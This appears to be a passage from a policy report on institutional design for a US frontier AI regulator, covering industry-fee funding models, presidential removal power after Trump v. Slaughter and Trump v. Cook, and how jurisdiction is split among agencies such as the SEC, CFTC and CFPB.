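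Under either remedy, a president elected on a promise to shrink the agency would have to persuade Congress first, and people who think agencies already answer too little to voters will see that as a defect. A guaranteed income also would not make a reluctant head spend it. The CFPB's savings, meant as a cushion, let both Mulvaney and Vought stop requesting money. A minimum income would therefore have to come with a duty to do particular work, and someone would need the right to sue if the agency didn't do it. The CFPB stayed open because its employees' union, consumer groups and state officials all went to court.

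### Charging nuclear licensees

Industry funding does not by itself free an agency from congressional control of its budget. Since 1990, the law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to collect most of its budget, at times nearly all of it, from the companies it regulates, but Congress still votes on that budget every year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers costs from the companies it regulates through two charges. It bills a company by the hour when staff work on its application or inspect its plant. It covers the remaining recoverable costs, such as research and general rulemaking, with annual fees divided among licensees of each type. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is about $5 million.

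Dividing a budget this way can raise the fee for each remaining payer when the industry shrinks. Suppose 100 reactors share a bill of $500 million, each paying $5 million. If 20 of them close and the commission's work stays the same, the other 80 must pay $6.25 million each. Reactor owners complained about this for years as plants closed. A 2019 law capped the annual fee for operating reactors at its 2015 level plus inflation and excluded some costs, including the work of preparing rules for advanced reactors, from the amount the fees must cover.

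The commission gains little by being lenient with a large payer, because Congress fixes its total budget and a bigger bill for one company does not give it more to spend. But under hourly billing, a newcomer with an unfamiliar design can pay more than an established company, because the review takes longer, and the newcomer pays before it has sold anything. Congress responded in 2024 by lowering the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactors. A frontier AI regulator that billed by the hour would have the same problem with a small developer whose model worked in an unusual way.

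The nuclear model also has two weaknesses. Because the industry provides the money, it expects a say in how the commission spends it, and Congress can still cut the total budget.

### Fees in return for deadlines at the FDA

The drug industry made a more explicit bargain. By the early 1990s, companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to review new medicines, and the agency said it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA agreed to performance goals. By 1997, the FDA was to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications, those for drugs that promised a significant advance, within six. The FDA could meet these goals without approving a drug, by sending the company a list of deficiencies in its application.

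Congress made the fees conditional on its continued funding of the FDA, so that it could not simply replace tax money with industry money. It also set the law to expire every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the size of the fees and what the agency will do in return. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, but since 2017 application fees have supplied only about a fifth of fee revenue. The rest comes from annual charges on drugs on the market, which give the FDA a steadier income than applications would.

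The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Industry fees paid for the extra reviewers, but the source of the money may not have mattered. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues concluded in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that more staff shortened reviews regardless of who paid for them. If they are right, Congress could have achieved much of the same speedup with appropriations.

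The AI Now Institute worries that companies get more than faster reviews for the fees they pay the FDA. The agency reports to them on how it used the fees and whether it met its deadlines, and it meets with industry far more often than with the public. The institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. That figure fits the drug programme better than the whole agency, because taxes pay for most of the FDA's food regulation.

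The evidence about the deadlines is better. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that once the deadlines existed, the FDA's approvals of new drugs bunched in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious.

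Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very imprecise. The plausible range for the first estimate ran from barely above 1 to more than 20. The deadline also may not be the cause, because a drug with confusing trial results takes longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline, and is also more likely to have problems later.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that their own analysis did not support its conclusion. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data and stood by the main finding. In 2012 Carpenter and other co-authors analyzed several decades of approvals in the *American Journal of Political Science* and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Most of this evidence comes from one research group, and the FDA disputed the original study, so the evidence supports a warning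 about deadlines more than an estimate of the harm.

If the harm is real, the deadline causes it, and the fee matters mainly because companies will not pay it without a deadline. An AI bill could include either one without the other. Romney's 2024 bill, for example, gave reviewers 90 days and charged no fees. Reviews were optional, so an understaffed office could have met every deadline by opening fewer of them.

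### Do higher fees buy gentler treatment?

It is hard to show that fees change how a regulator behaves, because the firms that pay most are also the largest, and large firms differ from small ones in many ways. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found a way around this in their 2014 working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. Bank supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charge banks according to their assets, and the charge on each additional dollar of assets changes abruptly at certain sizes. Nothing else about a bank changes abruptly at those sizes, so if supervisors' treatment of banks also shifts there, the fee is the likely reason.

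Kisin and Manela found that higher fees led to more lenient regulation. Banks that paid more operated with higher leverage, meaning they borrowed more for each dollar of their owners' capital. Kisin and Manela argued that this happens because supervisors worry about their budgets and have reason to keep banks that pay high fees content.

This is the closest evidence to what an AI levy would involve, but an American bank can often change regulators by changing its charter. Some fee-funded supervisors, including the now-abolished Office of Thrift Supervision, had to worry about losing banks this way. A frontier developer would have only one federal regulator, so it could not take its fee elsewhere. On the other hand, an AI regulator would collect from a handful of companies, while the comptroller's office collects from many banks.

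### A levy on frontier developers

Suppose Congress charged each of the largest frontier developers 0.5 percent of what it spends on developing AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, contains no such levy but has a suitable definition of these developers. Its top tier covers companies with gross revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

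For a company exactly at that threshold, the levy comes to

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million over three years, or about $16.7 million a year.

Six such companies would together pay $100 million a year, the sum the June 2026 House draft authorised for CAISI. Each would pay about $17 million, less than 0.6% of the more than $3 billion it spends on development each year. The regulator would lose a sixth of its budget if one of them stopped paying.

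The effect then depends on how Congress writes the levy. With a fixed rate, the agency's income falls to about $83 million. With a fixed budget divided among the payers, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the other five pay $20 million each and have a reason to complain. A merger of two of the companies does less damage, because the combined company would owe a levy on the spending of both.

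An equal split among six payers is also the most favourable case. If five companies each spend $10 billion over the three years and one spends $50 billion, the same levy raises about $167 million a year, and the largest company pays half of it. AI spending is uneven enough that a split like this is realistic.

The levy would give a regulator little financial reason to avoid an emergency order against a developer whose model posed a catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a dangerous model for 90 days before having to renew the order. Even if the order stopped all of a threshold company's development spending for those 90 days, it would reduce the base of the levy by only about $0.83 billion and cost the agency about $4.2 million in total.

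The larger danger comes from slow decisions. A strict testing rule might lead a company to move development abroad or to drop below the threshold, since it would owe nothing if it spent $9.9 billion. The agency would then lose the whole $16.7 million every year. That risk could affect which rules seemed reasonable to staff, even if they took no bribes and rarely thought about the budget. Companies would also largely decide for themselves which salaries and chips count as AI development, and the regulator's own income would depend on its audits of those decisions.

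Congress could reduce these problems without giving up the levy. It could start the levy at a lower threshold and raise the rate gradually, so that no company gains much by staying just under a threshold. The Treasury could collect the money, and the statute could fix the rate, so that the agency never bargains with companies over fees as the FDA does. An appropriation could cover part of the budget so that losing one payer would not cause an emergency, but Congress would have to vote on that part every year. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) instead proposes charging the companies that sell computing power, to dilute any one developer's influence, with upper and lower limits on the charge set in the statute.

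The lower limit solves part of the CFPB's problem, since it prevents anyone from setting the charge at zero. A levy that companies owe automatically would go further, because the agency's head would not have to request it.

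## Who runs the agency, and who can dismiss them

Russell Vought was able to stop requesting the CFPB's money only because President Trump had first fired its director, Rohit Chopra. Congress had tried to prevent such a firing when it created the bureau, by giving the director a five-year term that the president could end early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020, and in June 2026 it did the same for the members of a regulatory commission. Anyone designing an AI regulator now has to assume that the president can fire whoever runs it.

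### Directors, commissions and officials inside departments

A single director can act quickly because nobody else has to agree, and the public knows whom to blame. But policy can reverse the day the director changes. A commission decides by majority vote, which is slower but keeps policy steadier. The usual model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. The president appoints its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) sets out. Other regulators, such as the FDA, sit inside a department, and their heads answer to a cabinet secretary. The office proposed in Romney's 2024 bill would work the same way.

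Staggered terms delay a new president's control of an agency. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the five terms ends each 30 June. A president who takes office in January and inherits five commissioners from a predecessor can fill one seat each summer, so the president's appointees become a majority only after the third June, almost two and a half years into the term. Even then, the party limit allows the president's party at most three of the five seats.

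Both devices depend on the rule that a president may dismiss a commissioner only for cause. Without it, a president can fire three commissioners at once and leave the other party's seats empty.

### The arguments for and against insulation

People who favour insulation want the government to be able to make promises that last. A company building a reactor needs to believe that today's safety rules will still apply in ten years, so a promise the next president can cancel is worth less to it. Supporters of the FTC told Congress in 1914 that they wanted "a continuous policy", free from the effect of a changing White House. Alexander Hamilton had gone further in 1790, arguing that a national bank should be outside government control because even the suspicion of political meddling would gradually weaken its credit.

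They also worry about favouritism. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has warned that a president could turn an agency against political enemies and use it to reward allies. This is easy to picture with frontier AI, since the regulator would decide whether one of a handful of rival companies may release its product. Jon Wellinghoff, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told Trabish (2026), in *Former FERC officials concerned about Supreme Court Slaughter decision impacts*, that consumers would lose "the protections of informed regulatory review".

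The argument against protecting regulators from dismissal is that someone the public elected should answer for what they do. Rogers (2026) writes in *The executive branch needs an executive* that "Voters can fire a president, not a commissioner." Alessandra Caruso of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against regulatory overreach, complains of officials who set policy and prosecute people with "no meaningful check on their power" (Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*). Chief Justice John Roberts adds that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics because it becomes more dependent on Congress. In support, he cites a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and disagrees with him about the law.

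There is little evidence for either side. Selin found no sign that limits on choosing and dismissing leaders reduced the White House influence that federal executives reported. Sotomayor conceded that neither she nor her opponents could know whether presidential control would make government more accountable, and concluded that Congress should get to choose.

### Humphrey's Executor and Seila Law

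In 1926 the Supreme Court held, in *Myers v. United States*, that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later it made a large exception in a case about William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who had publicly accused his own agency of spreading socialist propaganda. President Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign and, when he refused, fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay.

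All nine justices sided with Humphrey's estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). They reasoned that FTC commissioners used no executive power. The commissioners acted "quasi-legislatively" when they filled in the details of a statute and "quasi-judicially" when they heard cases, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss them. Within weeks, the House added the same protection to the bill that set up the National Labor Relations Board. Congress later created dozens of agencies with this protection.

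Unlike the FTC, which had five commissioners, the CFPB had a single director. A law firm that the bureau was investigating challenged this arrangement, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) five justices held that Congress could not protect a lone director with so much power from dismissal. Seven justices, including the four who would have upheld the protection, agreed to strike down only that provision and leave the bureau's powers intact. Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a commission. President Biden was the first to benefit from the ruling. On his first day in office he asked for the resignation of the director Trump had appointed, and he later gave the job to Chopra.

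### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities", which is not one of the causes for removal listed in the statute. The legal question was therefore whether Congress could restrict his power to fire them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that it could not.

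Roberts began with the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to do this, and can be responsible for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the First Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first departments. He then turned to the FTC, which writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. An agency that carries out a law against private parties uses executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The Court overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

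An AI regulator that wrote testing rules and could block a model's release would do the same kind of work as the FTC. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any commission that wields executive power against dismissal without cause.

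Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress had protected commissioners since 1887, usually with the president's signature. The agencies she listed as likely to lose their independence include the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the CPSC, the Chemical Safety Board, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. As many as 48 agencies may lose it, a figure that Kagan gave in 2020 and Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) repeats.

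Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes on the understanding that they would be independent, and the president now controls those powers. To take them back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A founding statute for an AI regulator could avoid this problem by expiring after a set number of years, as the FDA's fee law does. The president could not then keep the powers by vetoing a repeal, but the regulator would disappear if Congress failed to renew the statute.

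The majority did not say whether Congress may still protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from dismissal. It also did not say what happens to "inferior officers", who work under another official below the president, or to ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that parts of the opinion were broad enough to reach nearly every federal employee. The Court also did not decide whether rules and penalties that agencies issued while they were independent remain valid, a question that the law firm Paul Weiss expects regulated companies to raise.

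### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose 14-year term runs to 2038. In August 2025 another official accused her of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded on social media that she resign, and soon afterwards sent her a letter of dismissal. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

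The Court ruled on the narrow ground that a governor with a fixed term and protection from dismissal is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline for doing so, which a social media post did not provide. The Court also said that "cause" at the Federal Reserve sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It did not decide whether the president may eventually remove Cook.

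The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors from dismissal without cause, but Justice Clarence Thomas did. The majority answered him by tracing the Federal Reserve back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had deliberately kept out of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

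A footnote in *Cook* makes it look doubtful that Congress could extend the Federal Reserve's exception to an AI regulator by putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve. The majority wrote that it did not "suggest that Congress could assign the Federal Reserve additional regulatory powers" remote from monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day reads this as a prohibition in its *SCOTUS*. The wording only withholds approval, but the exception rests on history, and no eighteenth-century body supervised anything like frontier AI.

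### What happened when leaders were replaced

The CFPB, which has a single director, changed course within days. In February 2025 Vought told staff to stop almost all work. In March the bureau dropped a lawsuit it had filed less than three months earlier against defendants including three of the largest US banks, over fraud on the payment network Zelle. In May it withdrew 67 guidance documents. Vought also tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to about 200, but the court order in the employees' lawsuit blocked the cut.

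In May 2025, Trump fired the three Democrats on the five-seat Consumer Product Safety Commission. The two remaining members, both Republicans, then withdrew a proposed safety rule for lithium-ion batteries in e-bikes and scooters, which the old majority had voted to publish. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated the Democrats in June, and the Supreme Court let the president remove them again in July. One of the Republicans left in August, leaving Peter Feldman to run the commission alone. Its statute normally requires three members for a vote, or two for a limited time after vacancies. But the agency kept announcing recalls, most of which companies agree to voluntarily.

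The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost only one member to dismissal, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair. On 13 June 2025 the White House emailed him to say that his position was "terminated". He was the first commissioner any president had fired since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson said the president had given no cause, and a White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

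Much of the White House's influence over the commission came in other ways. An executive order of February 2025 made independent agencies send significant rules to the White House for review, and the president settles any disagreement. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it spent at least seven months in that review. Energy Department officials joined a committee that steers the commission's reforms. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter regulation, resigned that summer after a meeting at which a White House aide made clear that the energy secretary was in charge. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports these details from interviews with current and former officials, many of them anonymous.

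Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senator Sheldon Whitehouse complained at the same hearing that the commissioners' votes on rules were no longer public.

Yet the commission was getting faster. It issued its first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade, months ahead of schedule, and finished a new licensing rule for advanced reactors nine months early. The administration's supporters can cite this record, but Whitehouse credited earlier laws and experienced staff. He quoted the head of TerraPower, the company that won the permit, who said the improvement began four or five years earlier. Nobody can yet tell whether safety has suffered, because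 the effects of weak reactor oversight can take years to appear.

The dismissals continued after *Slaughter*. Within two weeks, Trump removed the members of the Election Assistance Commission for failing to adopt voter identification and security measures (Turley, *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*, 2026).

### What can still insulate a US regulator

Congress may set qualifications for a job, such as a technical degree or years of experience with machine learning. Such requirements rule out the worst nominees but are easy to get around. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to have experience in emergency management. In 2025 David Richardson, who had none, ran FEMA as a "senior official performing the duties" of the post.

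Acting officials weaken Senate confirmation in the same way. Confirmation forces a president to choose someone a majority of senators will accept, which is a real constraint when the other party controls the Senate. But the CFPB had only acting directors from Chopra's dismissal into the autumn of 2026. Trump nominated a permanent director in November 2025, and the law on vacancies allowed Vought to stay as acting director while the nomination was pending. An AI statute could close part of this gap by allowing only a career deputy to fill in.

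Duties that courts will enforce are probably the strongest tool left. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. In 2010, for example, Congress told the CFPB to collect data on lending to small businesses. The bureau still had no rule in 2019, when advocacy groups sued. The settlement set a court-supervised timetable, and the bureau issued the rule in 2023, under a different president. The process took thirteen years, and the bureau has since postponed the compliance dates.

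Whether anyone can sue an agency for failing to act depends heavily on how the law words its duty. Courts rarely second-guess an agency's decision not to prosecute, and they can't enforce a power that an agency "may" use. Romney's bill said that the Under Secretary may review a model, so nobody could have sued if the office had reviewed none. Courts could enforce a duty to test every covered model within a fixed time if someone could show a concrete injury from the delay. A developer that needs a decision before it can sell could show this much more easily than a member of the public worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

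A duty to publish is a simpler safeguard. If staff must release their test results before the head decides, the head can only overrule them publicly. This doesn't prevent a bad decision, but it gives Congress, journalists and courts evidence they can use to challenge it. The change at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that the duty belongs in the statute, where a new chair cannot drop it.

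Civil service law still protects technical staff from dismissal for political reasons, though less securely than before. Supreme Court decisions going back to 1886 allow Congress to protect some inferior officers whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* neither overruled nor reaffirmed them. A chief scientist with narrow duties and no say over policy would have the best chance of keeping such protection. Dismissed employees usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but its own members have probably lost their protection from dismissal. An executive order of January 2025 also sought to move staff who influence policy into a category that is easier to fire.

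Voting rules may help a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party, but warns that either could slow or stop an agency. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members to act. In 2025 Trump fired one commissioner, others left, and by May the commission had too few members to do so. Such rules protect companies and citizens from an overactive agency, but they also make it easier for a president to keep an agency from doing anything.

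Congress could also separate investigation from rule-making. *Slaughter* leaves room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform, because they use no executive power. A board protected from dismissal could test frontier models and publish its findings, while an official whom the president can fire made the rules. It is unclear how far this would hold up, since Sotomayor's list includes the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents. It would be safer to put the board in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But the Court has held since 1986 that such an official may not execute the laws, so the board could not block a model's release. Other designs assign rule-writing to a private body that the president does not directly control.

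The president cannot appoint or dismiss the people who run state agencies. At California's privacy regulator, for instance, the governor appoints two of the five board members, and the attorney general, the state Senate and the state Assembly appoint one each. Congress can, however, override the laws that state agencies enforce.

### A protected regulator in Hungary

European Union law, unlike the US Constitution, limits when governments can dismiss one group of regulators. Each member country must have an independent data protection authority and may dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. These authorities already deal with AI companies. Italy's authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for several weeks in 2023.

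A Hungarian case tested the protection before the current wording existed. András Jóri began a six-year term as data protection commissioner in 2008. Parliament ended it early without dismissing him, by abolishing his office from the start of 2012 and creating a new authority under somebody else. The European Commission sued, and in April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law. The court reasoned that if a government could end a term early by reorganising the office, it could use that threat to make any commissioner obey.

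The ruling came more than two years after Jóri lost his job and did not reinstate him, whereas American judges kept Lisa Cook in office while they considered her case. But Jóri's protection was stronger in another way, because it came from a treaty system that the Hungarian parliament could not amend on its own. Congress could abolish the Federal Reserve's protection, or any that it gave to an AI regulator, with an ordinary statute.

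## Where one agency's authority stops and another's begins

A new AI regulator will share authority over AI with other agencies and the states. The FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI, the FTC already sues companies over deceptive AI products, and California and New York already have laws on frontier models. Congress has to decide whose view prevails when they disagree. When it has left this unclear for other products, agencies have fought over jurisdiction for decades, and sometimes nobody has regulated the product.

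### Four ways to divide authority

Congress can give one agency exclusive authority. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a commercial power reactor, so a builder knows where to apply, but no other agency can step in if the commission gets a licence wrong. Congress can also give two agencies overlapping authority, as the Justice Department and the FTC have in competition law. It can name a lead agency and require it to consult others, or transfer powers from existing agencies to a new one.

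Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that overlap between agencies is inevitable and hard to remove, because each arrangement gains defenders in congressional committees, agencies and industry. They also see advantages in overlap, since a second agency brings different expertise and can act if the first fails.

Overlapping authority stalls action when every agency has to agree. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land may need several approvals, and any one agency can block the line. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate these permits, and nine agencies signed a memorandum of understanding the next year. Applicants still had to go from one agency to the next, and in 2009 the agencies negotiated a second memorandum. Agencies routinely use such memoranda, but courts generally can't enforce them.

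A duty to consult can be weak or strong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may" ask other agencies about a new pesticide. Before it issues general pesticide rules, it must ask the Agriculture and Health departments, and if they write back within 30 days, it must publish their comments with its reply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must follow other federal agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence unless it publishes findings that the recommendations conflict with its legal duties. The Interior Secretary needs the EPA's agreement to issue rules on coal-mining waste, so the EPA can veto them.

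Romney's 2024 AI bill had one of the weaker consultation requirements, since the Under Secretary would have consulted partner agencies only as needed. Consultation can also come too late. Freeman and Rossi cite offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, where the agency approving the drilling had apparently made its decisions before the government's ocean scientists raised their concerns. A hospital regulator that first heard of a model on its release day would likewise be raising concerns after the decision had been made.

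### Fifty years of the SEC and the CFTC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks and bonds. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to regulate futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Most futures then were on crops and metals, but Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures and defined "commodity" broadly enough to include financial assets. By 1975 a Chicago exchange was trading futures on mortgage securities. When the SEC allowed another exchange to sell options on the same securities, the Chicago exchange sued and won.

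In 1981 the chairmen of the SEC and the CFTC, John Shad and Philip Johnson, negotiated a truce. The SEC would regulate options on securities, and the CFTC would regulate futures, including those on broad stock indexes. The accord banned futures on a single company's stock. According to GAO's *CFTC and SEC* (2000), the worry was that traders would use these futures as a substitute for the stock and so avoid securities law. Congress passed the accord in 1982, and it became law in January 1983.

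Investors could still make the same bet throughout the ban by combining two options, both of which the SEC allowed. If a stock costs $100, an investor can buy a call option, which is the right to buy the stock at $100 in three months, and sell a put option, which gives somebody else the right to sell it to the investor at $100 on the same date. If the price rises to $110, the investor makes $10 on the call, and if it falls to $90, the investor loses $10 on the put. Apart from the price of the options, a futures contract at $100 would give the same result.

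Even so, in 1999 the SEC was still asking Congress to preserve the accord. A year later the two agencies agreed to jointly regulate futures on single stocks and narrow stock indexes, while the CFTC kept sole authority over futures on broad indexes. Under one test in a CFTC synopsis of the deal, an index counts as broad if it has at least ten stocks, with no stock above 30 percent of the weight and the top five at no more than 60 percent. Futures on an index of nine stocks could therefore have two regulators, while futures on a similar index of ten had one.

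Congress lifted the ban in December 2000. Trading began almost two years later and never grew large, and the last American exchange for single-stock futures closed in 2020.

The law that ended the ban also left the much larger market for swaps without a regulator. Swaps are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments. In a credit default swap, for example, one party pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. In 1998 the CFTC had asked whether it should regulate swaps more closely. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly objected, and Congress told the CFTC to wait. The 2000 law then put most swaps between large institutions outside the CFTC's authority, limited the SEC to fraud cases, and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to these swaps.

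The insurer AIG later sold credit default swaps on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and in 2008 it could not meet the resulting demands for collateral. The government eventually committed about $182 billion to its rescue. A small agency for savings banks supervised AIG's parent company, but no federal agency regulated the swaps. The turf dispute was only part of the reason, since many officials in 2000 thought swaps needed no regulator.

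In 2009 the SEC and CFTC agreed that the SEC would oversee swaps related to securities and the CFTC those on interest rates, currencies and commodities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, CFTC to 'harmonize' rules*. Dodd-Frank adopted much the same split in 2010 and gave both agencies about a year to write most of their rules. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012 and with the SEC in late 2021. A bank that dealt in both types of swap was therefore subject to the CFTC's registration rules for almost nine years before the SEC's applied.

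Crypto assets restarted the original argument. A token can resemble a share when a company first sells it to raise money, and a commodity once thousands of people trade it. In 2023 the SEC and the CFTC both sued the crypto exchange Binance, ten weeks apart. In March 2026 they signed a memorandum in which they rejected a "turf war" mentality, but it is not binding and leaves their statutory powers unchanged, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) notes. Six days later the SEC published its interpretation of which crypto assets are securities, and the CFTC joined it, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC and CFTC Sign Landmark Memorandum of Understanding on Regulatory Harmonization* (2026).

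The CLARITY Act would write the boundary into law by moving oversight of an asset from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain counted as "mature" (Amendment, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). The House passed the bill 294 to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved it 15 to 9 in May 2026 (Coin360, 2026). But the Senate's agriculture committee oversees the CFTC, so senators also had to merge the two committees' texts. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* lists this among the reasons for the bill's delay, along with disputes over ethics rules and rewards on crypto deposits.

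On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (Stablecoin Insider, *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote*, 2026). The CFTC had already planned to proceed with crypto rules whether or not the bill passed (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*, 2026). If the agencies disagree again under a later president, they will have only the non-binding memorandum and their own interpretations to rely on.

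### What moved to the CFPB in 2011

Dodd-Frank left the SEC and the CFTC separate, but it transferred most consumer financial protection powers to the CFPB. Seven agencies had held those powers, and the bank supervisors among them cared more about keeping banks solvent than about protecting consumers. The transfer took effect on 21 July 2011.

| Agency | What moved to the CFPB | What the agency kept |
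|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Rules under most consumer credit laws; consumer supervision of its largest banks | Its smaller banks; credit rules for most car dealers |
| Comptroller of the Currency | Consumer supervision of the largest national banks | Smaller national banks; solvency of all national banks |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Consumer supervision of the largest savings banks | Nothing: Congress abolished it and gave the rest of its work to other bank regulators |
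| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Consumer supervision of its largest banks | Its smaller banks; deposit insurance |
| National Credit Union Administration | Consumer supervision of the largest credit unions | Smaller credit unions |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Rules on mortgage closing costs and some land sales | Fair housing law; mortgage insurance |
| FTC | Rules under the listed consumer credit laws | Lawsuits against lenders that are not banks; most car dealers |

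"Largest" here means more than $10 billion in assets.

One benefit of the transfer was a single set of mortgage disclosure forms. Home buyers used to get two overlapping sets, one under Federal Reserve rules and one under the housing department's. In 1996 Congress told the two agencies to simplify them, but more than a decade later buyers still got both. The CFPB, which had inherited both sets of rules, issued the combined forms in 2013, and lenders began using them in 2015.

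Disputes continued over the new limits of the CFPB's authority. Congress had exempted most car dealers, but the CFPB still regulated the lenders that buy car loans from them. In 2013 it warned those lenders that they could be liable if dealers' mark-ups on the loans discriminated by race. Dealers saw this as an indirect way of regulating them, and Congress overturned the guidance in 2018. In 2017 the Education Department ended its agreements to share student loan information with the CFPB and accused the bureau of overreaching.

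The Dodd-Frank Act planned for some conflicts between the CFPB and other agencies. The CFPB and the FTC can both sue a payday lender, but while one agency's case is pending, the other may not sue the same company over the same violations. A council of financial regulators can also set aside a CFPB rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking system. In 2017 the acting Comptroller of the Currency raised the possibility of such a vote on a rule about arbitration clauses, but Congress overturned the rule before the council acted.

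The transfer also removed the backup that overlapping authority provides. When Vought stopped most of the CFPB's work in 2025, the other agencies could not write rules in its place where they had given up that authority in 2011. The FTC and the states could still bring cases. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) warn in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* against treating overlap and coordination as one question. The mortgage forms were a coordination problem, and Congress might have solved it by giving the two agencies a joint deadline and a tiebreaker.

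### The case for sector regulators, and Britain's attempt

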